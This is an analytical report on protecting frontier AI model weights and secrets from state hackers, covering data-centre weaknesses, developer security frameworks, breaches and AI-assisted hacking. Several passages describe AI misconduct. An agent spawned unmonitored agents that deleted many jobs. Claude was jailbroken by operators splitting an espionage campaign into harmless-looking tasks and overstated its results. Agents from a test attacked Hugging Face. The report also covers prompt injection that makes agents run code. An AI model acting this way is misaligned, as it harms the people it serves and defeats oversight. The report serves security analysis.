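Most of this applies to any organisation that a state might target, but AI developers have further problems, many of which come from how training works. The chips in a cluster each do part of a calculation and must constantly exchange results, so the cluster carries an enormous amount of traffic, most of it internal. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes networks that connect tens of thousands of chips and let machines read and write one another's memory directly. Direct access saves time because the data bypasses each machine's operating system, but much security software works inside the operating system.

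A conventional company divides its network into sections and inspects the traffic between them. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found that the networks between AI chips have no points where a defender could do this. It also warns that monitoring tools that work well in offices may be unable to handle the volume of traffic on these networks. An intruder who reaches one machine in a cluster could therefore move to others more easily than in a well-run office network.

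According to Guo and Tomlinson, cluster hardware also fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can halt a training run that has been going for weeks. Unexpected restarts are therefore normal, which makes tampering harder to notice. The checkpoints that protect against such failures also give an attacker more copies of the weights to look for. RAND's experts gave the use of less secure copies a 5 for both classes of state operation.

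The system that administrators use to run the cluster is a more serious weakness. Each server contains a small separate computer, called a baseboard management controller, that lets staff restart the machine or update its built-in software remotely. It runs independently of the server's main operating system. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious code at this level can bypass many security controls and survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that a break-in to the management network can spread across a whole cluster. Such a break-in could be the shared flaw in the arithmetic above, since it gets beneath every layer of software at once. The Foundation recommends treating these controllers as part of the company's most sensitive network.

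### The cost of stopping

When an ordinary company suspects an intrusion, it can disconnect the affected machines and examine them. A developer that does the same to a training cluster loses expensive computing time and delays its model. If a cluster has 100,000 chips and an hour on each is worth $2 (again, illustrative figures), a one-day pause to check for an intruder costs $4.8 million. The Foundation for American Innovation lists this cost among the factors that complicate decisions about how to contain an attack.

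Deciding whether to pause a training run is harder because alerts are often ambiguous, like the one that exposed Storm-0558. A developer that paused for every such alert might never finish training a model, but waiting for proof gives an intruder more time. Developers do sometimes pause work, as OpenAI did with some of its research-cluster jobs after the Hugging Face incident, but by then OpenAI already knew that something had gone wrong.

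### Researchers, code and AI agents

Researchers who work directly on the weights often use code they wrote the same day. Requiring security staff to review every program that touches the weights would slow down much of the company. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with authorised access fell to something like the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

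Algorithmic secrets are spread even more widely than weights. RAND's benchmark keeps weights off laptops from SL2 upwards, which rules out many attacks on employees' own machines. The same rule could not work for algorithmic secrets, because researchers need them in their code, documents and conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal these secrets. Six are not on the list for weights, including drawing information out of a researcher in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Their experts judged several of the 44 feasible even for amateurs, because attacks such as using an exposed password depend mainly on the victim's mistakes.

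The code also depends on a lot of outside software. A training program typically needs drivers from the chip maker, open-source libraries such as PyTorch, and tools that assign jobs to machines. Each of these relies on further packages, and any one of them could give an attacker a way in. Guo and Tomlinson cite an attack in December 2022 in which someone slipped a malicious package into PyTorch's dependencies. They also observe that organisations often adopt AI tools faster than they can develop security procedures for them. RAND's SL5 benchmark would allow only software that the developer had written itself or obtained from an extremely reliable source. To meet it, a company would have to replace or vet much of the software its researchers use every day.

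AI agents add a new kind of insider. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, such as editing code or running experiments, and it can do more of this work if it has wide access to internal systems. Guo and Tomlinson count agents as insiders for this reason. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, security staff at leading AI companies worry that a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might accidentally reveal details of a restricted project to an employee who has no permission to see them.

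An outsider may also be able to manipulate an agent through the text it reads. RAND's catalogue includes attacks in which text given to a model causes it to run harmful code. The experts gave a lone professional hacker (OC2) at least a 40% chance of success with only five methods, including this one. That estimate dates from 2024, and RAND marked the method as one that could change very rapidly. Companies have since given agents much more to do, so opportunities for this kind of attack have probably grown.

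### Other companies' buildings and machinery

Developers often rent computing power, so another company may choose the hardware, employ the administrators and handle physical security. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" among a model's owner, the data centre's operator and the service's users, none of whom can check the whole system. The owner fears that the operator or another tenant will steal the model, while the operator fears that a tenant will run malicious code.

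Some training runs now also span several sites, because one site may not have enough power or cooling. Microsoft, for example, links distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model together (Guo and Tomlinson). This gives an attacker more buildings to enter and long cables on which to intercept traffic.

Power and cooling depend on industrial control systems, which are separate from the computers that do the training. An attacker who disabled these control systems could stop a training run without breaking into the cluster. States have already attacked industrial controllers, both with Stuxnet and in the Iranian attacks on American water and energy companies. The people who run the cooling may work for a different company from the people who protect the weights, and perhaps neither group sees the whole risk.

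*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) report that draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, lists this division of responsibility as one of three features of the most neglected problems. The other two are that the problem is unique to AI hardware and that exploiting it requires a state's capabilities. The report's main examples are side channels, tampering with equipment before installation, and covert removal of model weights.

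### Gaps in the standards

In many industries, a company can follow an established security standard and have an outside auditor confirm it. The Foundation for American Innovation compared the most widely used standards with the needs of a single-owner data centre used only to train advanced models. The standards included NIST's main catalogue of security controls, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the SOC 2 audits common among software companies. The Foundation found that much of their content was still useful, but that they were not designed for AI training.

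Some of the gaps are basic. The standards do not define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical assets, or offer common terms for incidents such as the theft of weights or the sabotage of a run. They assume that a defender can inspect internal traffic. Outside classified sites, they rarely require protection against leaking radio emissions. A developer can therefore pass a respected audit without anyone examining some of the methods a state would use. The Foundation suggests adding AI requirements to NIST's strictest existing set of controls, which would be quicker than writing a new standard. The Foundation chose the simplest case, so a rented site with several tenants would probably have more gaps.

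NIST has begun to fill some of these gaps. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, published in July 2026 and open for comments until 25 September, acknowledges that AI data centres have no established standards of their own. It analyses threats and makes some basic recommendations, intended as groundwork for later guidelines. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), points out that earlier NIST publications became requirements for government contractors.

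The draft covers only the computing environment, meaning the systems for access, management, computation and storage. NIST has left the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. At least five of the nine state-only methods in RAND's table, including armed break-ins and planted employees, fall mainly in those areas. A developer that followed every recommendation in the draft would still have little protection against those methods.

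### The advantage of size

Defenders of model weights do have one advantage that most organisations lack. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible assets" because they are too large to memorise and hard to move unnoticed, and RAND made a similar argument for concentrating on weights in its 2024 report. The two organisations' views are not fully independent, because Asher Brass-Gershovich co-wrote the IAPS report and was first author of RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic secrets. However, readers can easily check the argument against published models such as Kimi K3.

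Many people need to use the weights, but very few need to copy them. Most work with a model requires only its outputs or measurements of its inner workings. A developer can therefore put the weights behind a narrow software interface that provides these and has no command for copying the whole file. RAND recommends such interfaces from SL3 upwards. They would ease the dispute over how many people should have access, because people could use the weights without being able to copy them. The interfaces need constant maintenance, since researchers keep thinking of new things to do with a model.

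A file's size protects it less inside the cluster, where the system moves terabytes every time it saves a checkpoint. Guo and Tomlinson point out that AI data centres have very fast connections, some of them built to bring in huge sets of training data, so a thief could remove a large file quickly. The protection therefore depends on strict limits on how much data can leave. Size also doesn't protect algorithmic secrets or prevent sabotage.

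### Why companies don't work like classified sites

Governments have long experience of protecting secrets from other states, and companies would have to match it to meet RAND's SL5 benchmark. This would make their work slow. For example, staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. To protect algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe restrictions on foreign travel, a duty to report personal relationships and compulsory holidays, during which a colleague might notice something odd. At the highest level, they add on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work.

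Classified projects also divide their work into compartments, so that each person knows only part of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this the most important principle for protecting algorithmic secrets, and would forbid anyone to work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. They admit this is particularly hard in AI research, where a researcher often needs to combine ideas from several areas. Someone improving the training method may need to know about the data, the architecture and the chips.

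The experts consulted for both RAND reports argued most about the measures that would do the most harm to productivity and company culture. In the 2026 study, experts on both sides mostly agreed that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense. Experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered measures such as soundproofing and radio shielding essential against states, while some from commercial cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money.

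A government laboratory can often accept a year's delay to a project, but a company that expects a rival to release a better model within months has a strong reason to refuse one, especially if it cannot be sure that the rival will accept the same restrictions. IAPS adds that companies are likely to spend too little on security even without this pressure, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other companies and on national security. The restrictions also do not guarantee safety, since the NSA and the CIA accepted most of them and still lost their own hacking tools.

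## How well protected are the leading developers today?

OpenAI and Anthropic are at or slightly below SL3, according to security assessments that the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026. SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, while stopping most routine state operations requires SL4.

The newspaper's sources for the rating were two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Summaries of the report do not identify the assessors, give a date for the assessments, or show how closely the assessors followed RAND's benchmarks.

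Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, agrees with the rating. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers far too low against a state like China, according to Free Press Journal (2026). Her view may rest on the same assessments, so it may not be independent confirmation. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies could do a lot more and should be required to.

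According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), the rating suggests that both companies can withstand conventional cyberattacks. This may overstate their security, because a company below SL3 falls short of RAND's standard for protection against criminals and insiders as well as states. But RAND's levels are cumulative, so a company could miss SL3 by lacking a single measure. The rating also doesn't show how often a state operation would succeed, because RAND scored its attack methods only against companies with SL1 defences.

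Neither company disputed the rating in its published reply. Anthropic said countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment and called the problem a national security issue on which government and industry must cooperate. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

### Which attackers Anthropic leaves out

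Anthropic had already acknowledged much of this. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the company commits to maintaining or improving its "ASL-3" protections. These are security controls and misuse filters that it introduced in May 2025 and described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, explains which attackers these protections cover. They cover criminal groups, hacktivists (hackers with a political cause) and corporate spies, according to a security blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). They expressly exclude sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of zero-days, which Anthropic said no leading developer could yet stop. This leaves unclear how well Anthropic expects them to work against a state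 group that uses only known flaws, as Salt Typhoon did.

ASL-3 leaves out sophisticated insiders, which may help to explain the rating. RAND's OC3 class includes insiders with significant access, so a developer that did no more than meet ASL-3 could easily fall just short of SL3.

Anthropic lists ten controls on its model weights, including limits on outgoing data, a second person's approval for access to the weights, lists of permitted programs, physical security keys and hourly login checks for powerful cloud accounts. RAND recommends several similar measures. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six. It has a good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from judging how complete the controls are.

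Some incidents in the same report show how controls can fail. In one, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was monitoring neither the employee's AI use nor the further agents that the first one started. It found out because one of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs. In another incident, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic left its biological misuse filters off for outside contractors. According to rud.is, the filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026, and the setting that turned them off also turned off the log of what they would have flagged.

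Neither incident was a theft, and a company that disclosed less would look safer than Anthropic does. But the incidents show that a control can be missing for months without anyone noticing. This is a serious weakness against an attacker who is careful not to delete anything.

Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to protect. It is adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and it thinks models are improving faster than defences. It also expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes off other ways to use its models without safeguards.

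### Why Anthropic does not promise SL4

Anthropic thinks that some models need better protection than ASL-3. It recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for any developer whose models could replace the rare experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons with catastrophic potential. It recommends the same for models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them if other developers do not.

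Its reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped to add safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument partly holds for security, because a thief can choose the easiest target among several developers with similar models. It is weaker when one developer is clearly ahead, because only that developer has the best model's weights, and whether a state can get them depends largely on that developer's own security.

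If its models become able to automate AI research, Anthropic plans to complete what it calls "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. It would also keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats, including insiders. These plans do not commit the company to reaching a particular RAND security level by any date.

### What the other developers publish

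OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires security controls for models whose abilities OpenAI rates as "High", including layered defences, restricted access and regular outside audits. If a model reached the higher "Critical" rating, OpenAI would halt development until it had defined adequate safeguards and security controls. The framework does not use RAND's security levels or specify which classes of attacker the controls should stop.

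Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian-language summary of a July 2025 Financial Times report, describes new precautions at OpenAI. The company had begun to restrict who could know about new algorithms. Staff working on its o1 model had to check that colleagues were also on the project before discussing it in shared offices. OpenAI kept much of its technology on computers with no internet connection, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms and blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them.

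These are sensible measures, and some resemble the compartments used in classified work. But a rule that blocks connections by default still lets through any that are exempted. A year later, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was still reviewing research-cluster jobs with tools that could reach the internet.

Google DeepMind comes closest to adopting RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks or with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. It recommends SL3 for models that could substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Like Anthropic, Google presents these as levels for the whole field, and the framework does not state which level Google has reached.

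In its 2025 risk management framework, xAI, the developer of Grok, aims to stop motivated non-state attackers. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promises to restrict access to its riskiest models and protect them from theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition matters because protection against states is expensive.

Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their best models. Nobody needs to steal those, but the companies still have unreleased models and algorithmic secrets, and sabotage could harm them too. They also have capable opponents, such as the NSA, which stole Huawei's source code. None of the three is publicly known to have set a security level for unreleased weights.

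| Developer | Attacker covered | Level claimed | Outside check of weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies; not sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-day chains | Its own ASL-3; recommends about SL4 for the industry at higher abilities | No published rating; press report of SL3 or slightly below |
| OpenAI | No class specified | Its own "High" standard | Outside audits promised; press report of SL3 or slightly below |
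| Google DeepMind | Implied by RAND's levels | Recommends SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities | None known |
| xAI | Motivated attackers other than states | None on RAND's scale | None known |
| Meta | No class specified | None on RAND's scale | None known |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba | No known public standard | None known | None known |

None of these developers claims it could stop a top intelligence service from stealing its weights. The table mostly compares their promises, so it is a poor guide to which developer is safest. Google has defended its networks against state hackers since at least Operation Aurora in 2009 and may well be ahead of younger companies, but no public assessment confirms this.

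Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply by describing fairly weak protection.

### Known breaches of AI developers

AI developers have suffered several publicly known breaches, most of them by criminals, contractors or unidentified people. The table leaves out cases against employees, such as the former Google engineer whom a US jury convicted of stealing AI trade secrets.

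| Date | Developer | Route | What the outsider obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | NovelAI, a small US company | Break-in to its code repositories | Source code and image-model weights, which then appeared online |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Break-in to an internal discussion forum | Details of its AI designs |
| March 2023 | Meta | Leak after a release limited to researchers | Weights of its first LLaMA models |
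| From November 2023 | Microsoft | Russian intrusion through an old test account | Senior staff's email and some source code |
| January 2024 | Mistral, a French developer | Employee of an early customer | Weights of an older model |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | Break-in at Mixpanel, a data-analysis supplier | Names, email addresses and other details of some business users |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Contractors at outside vendors | Use of Claude Mythos Preview, but not its weights |

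The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI shows how easily methods can leak. The hacker read employees' discussions of the technology but did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. The company told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public, and the New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. OpenAI's executives had believed that the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, and they had not informed the FBI.

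The Microsoft case is the only one in the table that governments attribute to a state. Russia's SVR got in by guessing the password of an old test account that lacked multifactor login, one of RAND's SL1 measures. It used the account's permissions to reach the email of senior managers and security staff, and later some source code and internal systems. The intrusion concerns the whole industry because Microsoft builds AI models and runs data centres for other developers. There is no public evidence that the SVR took any model weights.

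The misuse of Claude Mythos Preview began with a supplier. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, because it was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to rud.is, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key that let them use the model. They had access for about two weeks, and Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. Anthropic reported that they had not accessed any weights or customer data.

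The Sociable's *Unauthorized access to Anthropic’s Mythos model raises AI security concerns* describes what appears to be the same incident. Citing Bloomberg, it reports that members of a private online forum gained access to the model on the day it was announced and did not use it for hacking. If a few curious people could use a restricted model for two weeks, a state could presumably do the same through a careless vendor. But access to a model is much less valuable than its weights, because the developer can revoke access at any time.

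Some exposures happened without a hostile person breaking in. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, containing chat records and secret keys. Anthropic accidentally published some of Claude's source code, according to Blaze Media's *Anthropic says its own new model is too dangerous for the public* (2026). In July 2026 about 700 AI agents from an OpenAI cybersecurity test took part in an attack on Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026).

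Outsiders obtained weights in three of the cases in the table. The public found out about all three because someone posted the weights online, which an intelligence service would have no reason to do. The Meta and Mistral leaks happened after the developers had given copies to others, so perfect security inside either company would not have prevented them.

### What the lack of a known theft shows

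No state is publicly known to have stolen a leading closed model's weights. The Israeli outlet ynet notes that the Financial Times report contained no evidence of such a theft either. This is only slightly reassuring, because a state could steal weights without the public finding out.

The absence of a publicly known theft is weak evidence of security if thefts are unlikely to become public. To illustrate with made-up probabilities, suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a leading model's weights. If such a theft would have had a 20% chance of becoming public by now, the absence of a publicly known theft should lower the estimate only to about 26%. If it would have had an 80% chance, the estimate should fall to about 8%.

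The record so far suggests a fairly low chance that the public would learn of a state's theft of an AI model. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim doesn't notice anything missing. State intruders have stayed hidden in other networks for years, and the models that a state would most want today are less than a year old, so a theft of one might not have been discovered yet. The developer may also keep quiet, as OpenAI did about a 2023 intrusion into its systems, or learn of the theft from a government that wants it kept secret.

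How a thief uses a stolen model might reveal the theft. If a company released the model under its own name, researchers could compare the two models' answers and might recognise the original. It is therefore reasonable to think that no state has handed a leading American model to a company for open release. An intelligence service that ran the model privately, for example to find zero-days or sort intercepted messages, would leave much less for outsiders to notice.

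OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of copying its models by training on their answers. This would not require access to the weights, so it does not count as weight theft.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its clusters by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing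 at AI companies.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced further steps in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that developers need to slow down enough to manage the risks of AI. Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, it has also created restricted clusters for its most sensitive weights, fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and replaced some outside software with its own.

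Outsiders can check very little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or will see when training starts. Anthropic had also mentioned the delay a month earlier in its stock market listing documents, giving protection against weight theft as a reason. The commentary accepts that the delay is probably real, because a false statement in those documents would carry legal risk.

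Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including the nonprofit METR, what it calls "employee-like access". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the evaluators have less access than employees do. Neither account mentions a test of Anthropic's defences against a simulated state attack. Such a test would be much better evidence of its security than a list of measures.

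Anthropic's six-week training delay lets it change its systems before the new weights exist, without interrupting an expensive training run. The delay alone would not stop OC4 or OC5 attackers, whose operations can last a year or more. It could help considerably against OC4 if Anthropic uses the time to close attack routes and search for existing implants. It would help less against OC5, since a state willing to spend years might already have access through a supplier or an employee.

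**Restricted clusters** are probably the most useful of the four measures against OC4. RAND's SL4 benchmark also calls for isolated weight storage, and an intruder who took over an ordinary employee's account would have one more barrier to cross. How much they help depends on details Anthropic has not published, such as how many people can use the clusters and whether they share a login system or management network with the rest of the company. An OC5 operation could still try to get in through the hardware, the building or one of the few people with access.

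Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, but this number is hard to interpret because the company has not said how many were serious. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, Amodei says the total is typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the total excludes the 5,087 flaws Anthropic found in other people's open-source software, of which the maintainers are confirmed to have fixed only 629.

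Fixing so many issues should make OC4 operations harder, since many state groups prefer easy routes. But even if the search found 99% of the issues, about 180 would remain, and an attacker may need only a few. The fixes would also do little against stolen passwords or zero-days in commercial products, which an OC5 attacker is likely to have already.

When Anthropic replaces an outside program with its own, a state has one fewer supplier through which to reach it. This helps most against OC4 groups that attack through suppliers, as the SolarWinds intruders did. They would have to attack Anthropic directly, which takes more resources and carries a greater risk of discovery.

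The drawback of in-house software is that fewer people examine it. Andres Freund caught the XZ Utils backdoor partly because the code was public and he was free to investigate it. An OC5 attacker could study Anthropic's own programs for years or recruit someone who writes them. Anthropic also still needs chips, drivers and built-in software from other companies.

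## How do AI systems that can hack change the contest?

AI models can now do much of the technical work in a hacking operation. They find flaws, write exploits, move through a victim's network and sort stolen data, and one operator can use them against many targets at once. People still choose most of the targets and decide what to do with the results. Models are little help in getting a spy hired or planting a device in a building, and much of a state's advantage over criminals comes from such operations.

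### A campaign run mostly by a model

In September 2025 Anthropic found that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, with "high confidence" according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic's own account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), includes no evidence for this attribution, so outsiders can assess how the attacks were carried out better than who was responsible.

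The operators told Claude that it was testing defences for a security company, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, and the human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. Even if every hour of Claude's work needed ten minutes of review, one person could keep six intrusions going at once.

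Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated its findings, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. The operators relied mainly on common open-source tools, and the campaign was much more remarkable for how little human labour it took than for its technique. The models it used are now more than a year old.

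### Better models, better exploits

In about a month of testing before its announcement in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic.

An attacker who finds a flaw still needs a working exploit. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, the same known flaws in the Firefox browser. The older model almost never produced a working exploit, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, often on the same flaws, as SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* reports. In a separate test on open-source software, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs.

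The model's ability to build exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting it, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic first offered the model through Project Glasswing, which let selected companies and open-source developers find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

Some researchers doubt that the restriction bought much time. The security company AISLE showed openly available models the sections of code that contained several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and the models could detect them, according to *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026). The test left out the harder task of finding the right section among millions of lines, but an attacker could cut a large program into pieces and give each piece to a small model. Smaller models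 might match Mythos Preview if their users had more technical skill and better tools, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan, and a state service is likely to have both.

Open-weight models matter because nobody can cut off a hacker who runs one on their own machines. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. If that lag applies to Mythos Preview, open models should now be roughly as capable as it was in April, although a lag in average benchmark scores may not hold for a skill as specialised as writing exploits. The estimate is consistent with a June warning from the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which expected advanced AI hacking to become broadly available within the year, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say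 advanced AI hacking models months away*.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents from an OpenAI test is good evidence that large numbers of agents can attack a working technology company, even without a hostile operator. It is weaker evidence of how well they would do against an organisation that was expecting a state to attack it.

### Does AI put lone hackers on a level with states?

The most detailed public evidence of how hackers use AI is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of its hacking cases involved a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

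| Operator | What AI did | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Ran phishing, sorted stolen data, rebuilt malicious software when security products detected it | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | Searched for flaws in security products around the clock | About 50 organisations targeted; more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
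| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Collected exposed passwords and keys, then moved through victims' cloud systems | More than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours |
| One French-speaking activist | Wrote exploits and built a search engine for stolen personal data | Inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Repeated one line of attack against many AI companies | About 30 companies attacked in four days |

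The last case is the most relevant to AI developers' security. The attacker tricked an AI supplier's automated testing system into revealing its keys to several companies' models. The stated aim was to access an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to do so failed. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, which is nearly the size of Kimi K3's weights.

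Anthropic concludes that AI has "leveled the playing field" between states and smaller groups, and that they now differ in intent rather than sophistication. For decades, investigators treated sophisticated technique as a sign of state involvement, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. If Anthropic is right, the skill shown in an attack will become a less reliable guide to who carried it out.

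The cases show only that one person or a small group can now attack dozens of organisations in a short time, which used to take a team. Anthropic says the attacks used familiar methods, such as stealing passwords, phishing and exploiting devices that lacked security updates. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, so they don't show what a typical hacker achieves with AI. Most of the victims were also probably much easier to break into than a leading AI developer. The activist, for example, got into several websites through a flaw in WordPress, a common publishing system.

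AI can replace much of the hackers' labour in an OC4 operation and some of their expertise, but it cannot give a lone operator legal protection or intercepted communications. It also helps little with the physical and human methods that make up most of RAND's state-only list. A capable individual with AI could plausibly do the work of the ten professionals in RAND's OC3 class, but could match only the software part of an OC4 operation.

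States also gain from AI, and they have more sources of information to combine it with. The Russian group in Anthropic's report got into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used guest data to choose targets, especially Ukrainian officials and drone makers. An intelligence service could target travelling AI researchers in the same way, and combine the guest data with passwords from earlier thefts or a report from an agent inside the researchers' company.

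A large intelligence service could gain a lot from extra labour alone. The NSA's GENIE programme, for example, had enough staff to make full use of only a fraction of its implants. AI agents that can search compromised machines and sort what is on them would let a service exploit its backlog of existing access, which a lone hacker doesn't have. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic saw signs that the operators passed access to other teams after the first intrusion, which would fit a division of work between gaining access and exploiting it.

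A simple calculation with invented probabilities shows why people can disagree about who benefits more. Suppose an operation succeeds only if the attacker has both technical skill and the necessary access.

| | Skill before AI | Skill with AI | Access | Success before AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone operator | 10% | 50% | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| State | 60% | 90% | 80% | 48% | 72% |

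AI raises the lone operator's chance fivefold and the state's by half, so the lone operator gains more in relative terms. But the difference between them grows from 47 percentage points to 67, because the state can use its new skill in many more places. The lone operator would gain much more where access was easy to get, as it was for many victims in Anthropic's cases.

AI developers will probably face more attackers of every class. A company at or slightly below SL3 can expect more people to become capable of attacks that its defences can barely stop, and a state service can run more OC4 operations with the same staff. A state that stole the weights of a model like Mythos Preview could also use it to hack without being monitored, which would make further thefts easier.

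### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages over attackers. They have the full source code of their own systems, they can test without fear of discovery, and a developer can use its best model months before anyone outside can. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal issues, which shows how quickly a company can work through code it controls.

Fixing other people's software is slower. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed. Months later, the company could confirm fixes for only about one in eight of the flaws it had found in open-source software. A volunteer maintainer has to understand each report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. AI can help with all of this, but it also produces reports faster than maintainers can deal with them.

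A list of unfixed flaws is also dangerous to keep, because a state that stole one from an AI developer would get a stock of zero-days without having to find them. But every flaw that a defender fixes may be one that some intelligence service was already keeping secret. Ablon's study found that zero-days had long lives before AI, and large-scale searches could shorten them considerably. Services would then have to replace their stocks more often, and might use their best tools sooner rather than risk losing them.

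Rewriting code in a safer language removes many flaws at once. Much important software is written in C or C++, where a small mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite parts of the computer's memory. Languages such as Rust check for most mistakes of this kind before the program runs. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) recommends moving critical components to such languages and using hardware protections that block whole classes of exploit. Translating millions of lines by hand would be extremely expensive, but models can do much of the translation. A safer language would not stop an attacker from logging in with a stolen password.

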